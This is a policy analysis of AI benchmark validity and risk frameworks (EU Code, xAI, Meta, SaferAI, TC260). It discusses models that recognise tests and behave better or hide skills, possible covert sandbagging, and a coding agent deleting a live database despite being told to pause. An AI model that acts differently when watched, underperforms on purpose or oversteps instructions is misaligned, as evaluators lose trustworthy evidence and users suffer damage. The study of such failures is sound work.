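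These results can't show that later models are safe. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, but newer models or specialised biology tools may not share this weakness. Novices are also getting more practice at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, and the results are even less suitable for judging a model released in late 2026.

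### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can make a model look less dangerous than it is. A model that behaves better when it notices a test will get a safety score that is too good, and one that deliberately hides a skill will get a capability score that is too low.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this ability inside six open-weight models. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read ordinary chat messages and benchmark questions, and used a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Given one of each, the classifier picked the benchmark question over 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model had recognised a test.

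An evaluator who counts only the times a model openly mentions being tested could therefore miss much of its test awareness. The classifier result also calls for some caution because benchmark questions differ in style from chat messages, and a model can register that difference without inferring that it is being tested.

The evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got better safety scores. These are correlations, but experiments on models' internal activity also suggest an effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model mentioned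 tests less and misbehaved more.

However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study that inserted or removed mentions of being evaluated in the reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects at most. The paper also notes that awareness affects different models in different directions. Awareness is therefore a reason to distrust a safety score, but adjusting every score by the same amount would not correct for it.

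The problem is more pressing for frontier models, which notice tests more often. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one such model's alignment because the model so often talked about being in a test. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would take an unauthorised shortcut left beside some hard hacking problems. It never did, although the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol usually had. But Astra often reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it, so its restraint in the test is weak evidence that it would show restraint elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accepts that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

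### Low scores from small budgets

A model can also score badly because of poor elicitation. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example with better instructions, extra tools or more computing power. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

UK AISI has measured part of this effect. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six frontier models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow and let them submit repeated answers:

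| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

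The gains differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. In medicine, extra tokens barely helped. But in a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models UK AISI tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are a lower bound on what they can do. Newer models also made better use of large budgets, so a fixed limit may understate each generation's abilities by more than the last.

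A test that gives models too much help can overstate danger. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the software told models whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it did not. The higher figure suits hacking, because a hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but it may overstate the danger from laboratory advice, because someone following bad advice may not find out for weeks.

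### Better tests and what they can repair

People who rely on benchmarks can answer many of these criticisms. They can guard against leaks, for example, by keeping some questions secret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, which makes its models' scores look suspect. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the 20 problems that Epoch AI holds back and 25% of the 28 that OpenAI has. The difference is not statistically significant, and a leak would have produced the opposite pattern. Held-out questions work well against leaks but don't address saturation or evaluation awareness.

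Desai and colleagues left out multi-turn tasks, so their findings don't apply to cyber ranges. A range has a stronger claim to construct validity than a set of written questions because a model has to do much of what a real intruder does. But the sample is smaller. The Last Ones, for example, is a single network, and a model could happen to be good or bad at that one.

Human baselines make scores easier to interpret if the people tested resemble those who pose the threat. Beating biologists on a written test is weak evidence that a model can help a novice, as the laboratory trial found. Baselines can also correct an unfair impression of models. In Humanity's First Exam, people working without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family, on a single attempt, which is below the top models' scores. The exam didn't test whether people could be right 16 times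 out of 16, so it doesn't show that models are less consistent than humans.

Error bars keep readers from overinterpreting small differences. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9% for consistency, with a margin of error of 5.2 points, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8%, with a margin of 5.8, so the exam doesn't show which is more reliable. But error bars could not settle the argument over CAISI's eight-month lag, because that argument is mostly about which tests to include.

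For a regulator, the most valuable use of a benchmark may be to rule a risk out. If a model fails an easy version of a dangerous task under generous conditions, it very probably can't do the real one. This is sound reasoning, but it takes more failures than people tend to expect. Suppose a model fails every attempt at a task. The highest success rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is:

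| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

UK AISI usually runs ten attempts at each automated task, and can therefore miss a skill that a patient attacker would find useful. The calculation also assumes that the model is trying to succeed. UK AISI searched past tests and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, but Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if GPT-6 Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It is therefore harder to safely rule out a risk for the frontier models that regulators worry about most than for weaker models that fail by a wide margin.

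### Which conclusions a score supports

These findings support some inferences from a score much better than others:

| Evidence | Conclusion | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| High score on a realistic task | The model can do that task in those conditions | Well, unless it had seen the answer or cheated |
| High score on expert questions | A novice with the model could do the work | Poorly, without a trial involving people |
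| Low score | The model lacks the skill | Only after many attempts with a large budget, and if the model was trying |
| Good behaviour in a test | The model will behave well in use | Poorly, if it can recognise tests |
| Two models with full marks | They are equally dangerous | Not at all |

The first row is the most reliable because a model is unlikely to succeed by accident but can fail for many reasons. Even then, the score measures only the model's contribution to the harm.

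Nobody knows the sizes of the errors in benchmark scores well enough to assume that they cancel out. Suppose a model gives correct advice on 60% of laboratory problems, and would do so on 72% with a larger budget. If novices can act on only half of the correct advice they get with the larger budget, they solve 36% of the problems, and the original score of 60% was far too high as a measure of danger. If they can act on 90% of it, they solve 65%, and the score was slightly too low. The errors cancel out only if novices can act on about 83% of the correct advice.

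Only a study of people using the model can measure that percentage, and such studies are slow. Hong and colleagues' participants finished their laboratory work in August 2025, and the results came out the following February, by which time Anthropic had moved from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6.

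## Whether a list of risks can settle a decision

A bare list of risks gives an official no likelihoods, no ranking and no point at which to act, which is the usual criticism of taxonomy-led assessment. Regulators, researchers and companies have all tried to supply what is missing. They have made the most progress on setting a point at which to act, and the least on how much harm to accept, a decision they can't settle with a list or a test.

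How much the gaps matter depends on the decision. A company about to release a model needs a limit for each risk, but it doesn't need to know whether cyberattacks are worse than job losses. A finance ministry dividing a budget has to rank the risks, though it could manage without limits.

### Four fixed risks and a search for others

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns a risk list into a procedure for deciding whether to release a model. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies can voluntarily use the Code to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for a risk of large-scale harm. The drafters expected that chapter to apply to about 5–15 companies.

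The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the English text hosted by an American non-profit, sets out the procedure. Every company that signs must assess four risks:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or more damaging |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
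| Cyber offence | Making large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks easier or more damaging |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers |

The company must also search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This part of the Code reflects the argument from coverage, that harms outside the tests still occur. The search must consider past incidents and information from the EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies.

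A risk found in the search counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. People can disagree about whether a risk meets these conditions. The Code mentions intimate images made without consent as an example to consider, but a company could reply that much weaker models can produce them too.

For each risk on the final list, the company then:

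1. writes scenarios of how the harm could happen
2. gathers evidence from tests of the model and from other sources, such as incident records and expert interviews
3. estimates the probability and severity of the harm
4. compares the result with limits it has set in advance, allowing a safety margin
5. goes ahead only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable

If a risk is not acceptable, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or keep it off the market.

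The limits for the four fixed risks must be measurable capability tiers, including at least one the model has not reached. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that crosses the next tier. These requirements address the complaint that lists give no point at which to act.

The safety margin matters because tests can understate what a model can do. UK AISI found that larger token budgets raised scores on some benchmarks by about 12 points. Suppose a tier begins at 50% on a hacking test and a model scores 40%. A company that allowed for a 12-point error would treat the model as having reached that tier.

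Under the Code, a company can skip the outside evaluation for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The new model qualifies if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, raises no materially different scenarios and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. Treating a low score as evidence of safety is one of the weaker uses of a benchmark, so the judgment depends heavily on the other two conditions.

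### Who sets the limits, and who checks them

The Code leaves the most important choice to the company, which defines its own risk tiers and justifies them to the AI Office. Two companies could follow the same procedure, get the same test results and reach opposite decisions if one set its tier higher.

This discretion makes supervision difficult. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what "safe" means and when to stop testing. The taxonomy would list decisions instead of harms, and companies would remain free to make those decisions themselves. It could help the AI Office find out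 why two companies disagree.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For companies that have signed the GPAI Code of Practice, the Commission concentrates on whether they keep to it, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that have not signed must comply with the Act in some other way.

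Enforcement has begun with requests for information. The AI Office sent the first formal ones on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter urging the EU to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. The letter also objects that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. This seems accurate, since companies set their own limits, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed.

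### From a tolerance to an indicator

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has a scheme that would make the choice of limit more explicit. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, borrow it largely from aviation and nuclear power. It has three main parts:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The most risk that anyone should accept | At most a 10% chance a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure |
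| Key risk indicator | A measurable sign of danger, with a threshold | The model completes a chosen set of hacking tasks |
| Key control indicator | A measurable sign that safeguards work, with a threshold | Safeguards block a stated share of harmful requests |

The second and third examples are simplified illustrations, and the first is from Campos and colleagues. They link the indicators with a rule that if a model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards must reach the matching control threshold. If the safeguards can't, the company must pause development. Fixing any two of the three parts determines the third.

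The hard step is matching test results to levels of risk. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts through a Delphi survey, in which they typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. For example, the experts might decide which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points. Testers would then build a benchmark from tasks of that kind.

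Unlike most benchmark scores, a score on that benchmark would have a stated meaning outside the test. But as with UK AISI's threat models, that meaning would be only as accurate as the experts' guesses about what holds attackers back.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance, as they do for aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI regulators have set no comparable figure, and they have far less evidence to base one on than aviation, which has decades of flights and accidents to draw on. Campos and colleagues accept that full quantification is too difficult for now, so they would describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability.

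### Which number a benchmark could inform

A simple invented case shows what the calculation needs. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of a certain kind each year, 1% of them succeed, and each success does $1 million of harm. A new model would raise the success rate to 2%:

harm without the model = 1,000 × 1% × $1 million = $10 million a year

harm with the model = 1,000 × 2% × $1 million = $20 million a year

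The model therefore adds $10 million of harm a year. Only one of the four figures behind that result has much to do with testing the model:

| Figure | Invented value | Likely source | Could a benchmark inform it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 1,000 | Police, insurers and security firms | No |
| Success rate without the model | 1% | Incident records | Hardly |
| Success rate with the model | 2% | Model tests, uplift studies and expert judgement | Partly |
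| Harm from each success | $1 million | Insurance claims and victims' accounts | No |

Even estimating the third figure requires more than a benchmark score. A model might solve 70% of hacking challenges and still raise criminals' success rate by only one percentage point, because most attacks fail for reasons other than a lack of hacking skill.

The model might also change the other figures. If it made attacks so cheap that criminals attempted 2,000 a year, the total harm would be $40 million and the added harm $30 million. The model's benchmark score would be the same in both cases, although the second adds three times as much harm.

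SaferAI's if-then rule can be added to the example. Suppose a regulator will tolerate $4 million of added harm a year, and that safeguards work by denying the model's help to a certain share of attackers. A more capable model then needs stronger safeguards:

| Success rate with the model | Added harm without safeguards | Share of attackers the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 million | 60% |
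| 3% | $20 million | 80% |
| 5% | $40 million | 90% |

A company whose safeguards stop 85% of attackers could release the first two models but not the third. This result is much closer to a decision than a list entry or a hacking score, but it depends entirely on the $4 million, and testing cannot show whether that figure is right. The regulator has to weigh the harm to victims against the model's benefits to everyone else.

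The regulator also has to decide what to compare the model with. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model raises the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point. Each company can truthfully report that it added $1 million of harm, well within the tolerance, but together they have added $10 million. A regulator that limits the harm from each model therefore needs to limit the total as well.

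### Two companies' thresholds

Some AI companies have published limits of their own, and xAI and Meta show two very different ways of writing them. xAI used test scores. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which dates from August of that year, covered malicious use and loss of control. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes its two conditions for deployment:

- the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries
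- the model is dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a test of honesty

Anyone with the test can check whether a model meets limits like these, which is a considerable advantage, but the limits don't correspond to any particular amount of harm. A model that answered 4% of restricted queries would pass. If each attempt were independent, someone who rephrased a forbidden question 20 times would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.96²⁰). Whether that matters depends on the question and on whether the answer would help an attacker.

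The limit on dishonesty is weaker still, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. According to the same critique, MASK also has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", in which a model's goals would lead it to do enormous harm. A model could be honest about trivial matters and still be dangerous, or tell many harmless lies.

A numerical limit also constrains a company only if the company treats it as binding. xAI played down the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1 because it had designed the model for coding, although the published condition made no exception for coding models.

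The 2025 limits may no longer apply. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written to comply with a new California law, followed in December, and its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June.

Meta starts from outcomes instead. In version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company names catastrophic outcomes in three areas (cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control) and describes scenarios that could lead to them. One cybersecurity scenario is a model that finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take expert teams at least a month to find, for significantly less money or time. Meta then places each model at one of three levels:

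| Level | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Meta may deploy it |
| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Meta deploys it only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and safeguards can't prevent it | Meta continues development only if the risk is within acceptable levels |

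These levels rightly concern harm rather than a score, but they are much harder to check, because none has a probability attached and "substantially contribute" has no number. Two honest reviewers could disagree about the level in the invented example. The model doubles the success rate of attacks, which sounds substantial, but $10 million a year may not be the "significant financial loss" that Meta's cybersecurity outcomes describe.

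Meta's list is also limited to outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible to bring about in the same way without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. A slow decline in doctors' skills would fail the last test. Meta says it handles gradual harms through other processes, which is reasonable, but it means a "moderate" rating does not cover those harms.

For loss of control, Meta looks for failures in the means of control instead of listing every disaster that might follow. One such failure is that a model's performance in tests no longer predicts its behaviour in use. Including this failure is sensible, but it creates a problem for the rest of the framework, because if tests stopped predicting behaviour, Meta could no longer rely on them to place a model at the right level.

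Other limits fall between these two. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but does not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control partly by events, including autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This definition is easier to apply after an incident than before a release.

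### How the company frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI compared 12 companies' safety frameworks with the standards of older high-risk industries. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored each one from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The companies did particularly badly on the matters that a list most needs to have added:

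| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| A process for finding unknown kinds of risk | No company above 10%, and most at or near 0% |
| Defining a risk tolerance | All below 25%; Meta highest at 22%, then OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13% |
| Expressing the tolerance as probability × severity | No company does so |
| A clear policy of stopping if safeguards fall short | No company above 50% |

The first row is a problem for most of the companies, which begin with a list of only two to four risks. They lack the broad coverage that justifies a long list, and they have no way to discover what their short one leaves out. Campos and colleagues recommend finding missing risks through open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers outside the set categories. The EU Code also requires open-ended testing, so companies that signed it may now do better.

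A company that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. Companies could therefore close much of the gap by copying one another, without waiting for better science. The exception is defining and applying a risk tolerance, where no company has a good model for the others to copy. Even the combined company would score only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation as a whole.

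The scores measure companies' documents rather than their behaviour, so a company would do well with a detailed policy that it ignored, and careful staff would not make up for a vague one. Stelling and colleagues give full marks to a clear threshold even if it is much too high. They also took their criteria from SaferAI's scheme, so the low scores partly show that companies have not adopted that scheme. SaferAI had helped to write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42.

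Some of the judgements are debatable. For example, Stelling and colleagues report that no company sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards, such as a refusal rate above 99%, but xAI's lax limit of 1 in 20 answers looks like one. Some of the documents are also out of date, since Anthropic and Meta have published new versions. These problems would not explain near-zero scores on finding unknown risks, because a reader can easily check whether a framework describes a process for finding them.

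The law may discourage companies from being more specific. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, and a promise to pause at a stated score is much easier to violate than a statement that the company "may consider" pausing. Regulators who want precise limits will probably have to require them, as the EU Code does for its four fixed risks, and then judge whether the chosen levels are too lenient.

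### When a number is worse than a judgement

Defenders of risk lists can reply that a made-up number is worse than an honest judgement. An official who reads that a model will add $10 million of harm may forget that the figure depends on a guess about the number of attacks. The critic of xAI calls the company's limits "near-meaningless" because meeting them is little evidence of safety, yet the company could still announce in a press release that a model had passed. The EU Code accepts qualitative estimates, such as "moderate" or "unlikely", and TC260 and Shanghai AI Laboratory use grades and coloured zones rather than sums of money.

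If three of the figures in the invented example (the number of attacks, the rise in the success rate and the harm from each success) could each be half or double the estimate, the added harm could be anywhere from $1.25 million to $80 million a year. The top of that range is 64 times the bottom because the errors multiply. Reporting only the $10 million would be misleadingly precise.

But describing a risk in words can obscure as much as giving a number. If one expert takes "unlikely" to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 20%, they can sign the same report while disagreeing by a factor of 20. If the report instead gives a numerical range and states its assumptions, an outsider can see which figure most affects the result and ask for better evidence on it.

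A wide range can also settle a decision. If the regulator's tolerance were $100 million a year, the model would be acceptable even at the top of the range, and more research would not change the answer. With a tolerance of $4 million, the limit falls inside the range, so the calculation isn't enough to settle the decision. The regulator could then wait for better evidence, or require safeguards strong enough for the worst case, meaning they would have to stop 95% of attackers instead of 60%.

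Multiplying probability by severity works less well for the rarest and most severe harms. Estimates of the probability of an engineered pandemic might differ by a factor of thousands, and multiplying them by an enormous number of deaths would produce a range too wide to use. For such harms, it is probably better to base the decision on a described scenario that nobody should accept and a stated judgement about how close a model has come to enabling it.

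## Where Chinese and international frameworks agree and differ

Chinese and international frameworks name most of the same severe dangers, but they agree less on what each danger covers and share no threshold at which anyone must act. These gaps matter because governments can pool their evidence on hacking or weapons only if they are measuring roughly the same thing. The gaps also affect how much to read into the similarities. Some observers see real shared concern, while others think the frameworks use the same words for different aims.

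### Eight risks in four frameworks

In this table, "fixed" means that every company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must assess the risk:

| Risk | International AI Safety Report | EU Code | TC260 | Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Own entry | Fixed | Own heading, with three entries | Own area |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own entry | Fixed, with nuclear and radiological | Help with weapons knowledge (version 1.0) | Own area |
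| Loss of control | Own entry | Fixed | Secondary risk and guiding principle | Partly, through self-replication and uncontrolled AI research |
| Deception | No entry of its own | Not fixed | Models that deceive evaluators | Own area |
| Manipulation | Own entry | Fixed | Emotional manipulation by companion machines | Own area |
| Labour effects | Own entry | Not fixed | Falling demand for labour (version 2.0) | None |
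| Illegal content | Criminal uses of generated content | Not fixed; intimate images are an example to consider | Illegal output, under models and data | None |
| Supply chains | No entry | Not fixed | Insecure components; cut-offs by other states | None |

The TC260 column describes version 3.0 unless it names an earlier version. The Shanghai column uses the seven areas of the July 2025 study.

All four frameworks cover hacking, weapons, manipulation and, at least in part, loss of control. These dangers depend heavily on a model's abilities, so testers in Shanghai and London can both write tasks that measure those abilities.

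Purpose explains many of the other differences better than nationality does. The EU Code and the Shanghai framework help developers decide what to do with a model, and neither requires them to assess its effect on jobs. The Safety Report and China's official list, from TC260, are also for governments, which have to deal with unemployment whatever its cause. The Shanghai framework therefore looks more like the EU Code than like the TC260 list.

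Both Chinese frameworks single out deception, while the other two frameworks do not. This contradicts the common assumption that Western frameworks focus on rogue AI and Chinese ones on content. The difference is probably small in practice, since an evaluator could hardly assess loss of control without asking whether a model deceives its testers.

### The same names with different definitions

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and TC260 translates it as "safety" in the framework's title but as "security" in the committee's name. A foreign ban on chip sales therefore fits easily into a Chinese list of *anquan* risks, though it would look odd in an English list of ways AI can go wrong.

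Definitions of loss of control differ in how serious an event has to be. Qiao and colleagues describe a July 2025 case in which an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes. TC260 calls agents whose behaviour gets out of control a prominent risk, so a Chinese official could reasonably count this case as loss of control. The EU Code addresses large-scale harm, and the deletion of one company's database would probably not qualify. Chinese and EU officials could therefore report very different numbers of loss-of-control incidents even if they agreed on the facts.

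The frameworks also differ on manipulation. The EU Code covers influence on large populations or important decision-makers, while TC260 includes a care robot that makes one lonely person dependent on it. Evaluators would learn little about the robot's risk from a test of political persuasion.

Leaders can also agree on a term that makes the definition less clear. The White House said after the September 2026 summit that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Qiao and colleagues reserve "artificial superintelligence" for systems that match or substantially exceed the best human performance across important fields, and note that the term has no settled definition. The coding agent that deleted the database would not meet that definition. An agreement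 on "super intelligence" could cover every AI product if the term simply replaces "artificial intelligence", or almost none if it is used as Qiao and colleagues use it.

### No common threshold, but some common tests

Suppose a model gets through a realistic simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The four frameworks would treat the result like this:

| Framework | What follows from the result |
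|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | More evidence for the cyberattack entry, with no action required |
| EU Code | Depends on whether it reaches a tier that the company has set |
| TC260 | Depends partly on where and how widely people will use the model |
| Shanghai framework | Stronger countermeasures and controlled deployment, if the yellow line describes such a network |

Two governments could therefore accept the same test result and still disagree about whether the developer should release the model. Someone must also have the authority to enforce thresholds. In August 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced that several models had crossed a key threshold on its monitoring platform and that its risk indices had risen severalfold, but Concordia AI can't make developers respond to such warnings.

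Chinese and international frameworks agree more on how to test models than on what to test for. CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, found in November 2025 that Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks used overlapping methods. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT said foreign tests tended to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focused more on whether models complied with domestic laws, policies and values.

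Chinese and international frameworks have since become more similar in the risks they cover. In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its safety benchmark, which, according to AI Safety in China, added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT's main safety report, published three months earlier, did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has used UK AISI's testing software. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's view that the laboratory's work had converged with British and American evaluations in both risks and methods. But scores from the same software may not be comparable, because institutes can still prompt a model differently, as the American and British institutes did.

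### The World Internet Conference report

Chinese and foreign experts have tried to build a common account in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, released in November 2026. The World Internet Conference, China's most prominent forum on internet governance, published the report. The CAC, China's internet regulator, organises the conference. Two of the report's three leaders work in Beijing, at Renmin University of China and Beijing-AISI, and the third, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at the University of Cambridge. Contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, the British Standards Institution and SaferAI. However, the writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference, so the report is better evidence of what Chinese experts will publicly endorse than of a compromise negotiated with foreign experts.

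Qiao and colleagues sort risks into five areas by impact:

| Area | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Cloned voices impersonating senior US officials | Many incidents, rising fast |
| Information integrity | A fake video of an Irish presidential candidate withdrawing | Continued spread; unreliable detection |
| Critical systems | Many banks relying on the same few AI suppliers | More high-risk uses |
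| Social cognition and structure | Fewer jobs for young people | Effects still emerging |
| Catastrophic and existential | A highly autonomous system that escapes human control | Mainly capability tests and expert judgement |

They draw on three kinds of evidence: safety tests for dangerous capabilities, incident records for actual harm, and expert judgement for long-term and high-impact risks. The incident records come from a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It logged about 2,700 media-reported incidents and hazards in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, and had passed 4,600 by the end of August 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 6,900. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increase may only mean that journalists are writing more about AI.

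The three kinds of evidence don't cover the five areas equally. Fraud leaves victims and police records, which can show whether a worrying test result was right. Catastrophic risks have produced few incidents, so assessments of them rely mostly on tests and expert opinion, with little to check either against.

To set priorities, Qiao and colleagues ask how urgent a risk is and how bad its consequences could be. Urgency depends on how often harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how long anyone has to intervene. Consequences depend on reach, duration and whether the harm is reversible:

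| | Local, easily corrected consequences | Widespread or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Less urgent | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |
| More urgent | Rapid response to contain the harm | Assessment before deployment, with ways to intervene afterwards |

The scheme has no numerical thresholds, so officials in two countries could classify the same risk differently. CAICT considers likelihood as well as severity and technological maturity when setting priorities, which helps explain why loss of control got only medium-to-low priority. Qiao and colleagues don't treat likelihood as a separate dimension. They want particular emphasis on safeguards before deployment for advances that could lead to superintelligence, and a cautious approach to related research until developers have established adequate safety. The two Chinese-led schemes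 therefore differ on how much priority to give loss of control, the risk that gets most attention abroad.

The report also assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with frontier AI, using 130 detailed indicators. The countries include China, the United States and the United Kingdom. These shares of them had relatively stable arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
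| Monitoring for signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Red teaming and testing of whole systems | Under 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Limiting risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

On these figures, governments are much better at writing standards than at stopping a dangerous deployment. The assessment uses only public information, so it can miss confidential preparations and give credit for arrangements that work badly in practice. The figures for poorer countries are especially unreliable because that group includes only Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Qiao and colleagues say their findings are not a ranking.

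Like the UN panel, they leave out military uses. This probably makes agreement easier, but it also excludes a subject on which the two largest AI powers have good reason to distrust each other. Xi and President Biden did agree in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

### When the other country is the risk

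In version 3.0, TC260 warns that certain countries use "unilateral coercive measures" (translated), such as export controls, to maliciously block the global AI supply chain. It says this could cut off chips, software, tools and services. TC260 names no country, but the United States is the obvious candidate.

In September 2025, CAISI made a similar complaint from the US side, using a benchmark where China had used a taxonomy. It scored DeepSeek's models on how far they agreed with Chinese Communist Party narratives.

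Each item reflects a reasonable concern. A hospital that depends on a foreign AI service has a safety problem if the service stops suddenly, and a student who asks a chatbot about history should not get propaganda. But in each case the hazard is a rival government's policy, so that government is unlikely to accept the item as part of a shared standard.

A common test of political content would be particularly difficult because the two governments want opposite results. CAISI would count answers that repeat Beijing's official line against a model, while a Chinese test of compliance with domestic policy might count them in its favour. Chinese institutes run tests of this general kind. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) mentions evaluations for output that China considers harmful to its national image. *How China Views AI Risks and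 What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the Party's focus on information content "unwavering".

The supply risk is easier to describe neutrally. Qiao and colleagues cite a finding by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that a few suppliers dominate the chips, cloud services and models behind generative AI. If one failed, many banks could lose service at once, whether the cause was a sanction, a fire or a software fault. An American regulator could accept that wording without conceding anything about export controls. China's position has also become more complicated, since by October 2026 it had new AI export controls of its own, according to Concordia AI.

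### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes itself as China's version of an AI safety institute, but its work is very different from UK AISI's:

| | UK AISI | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Government body | Network of existing institutions |
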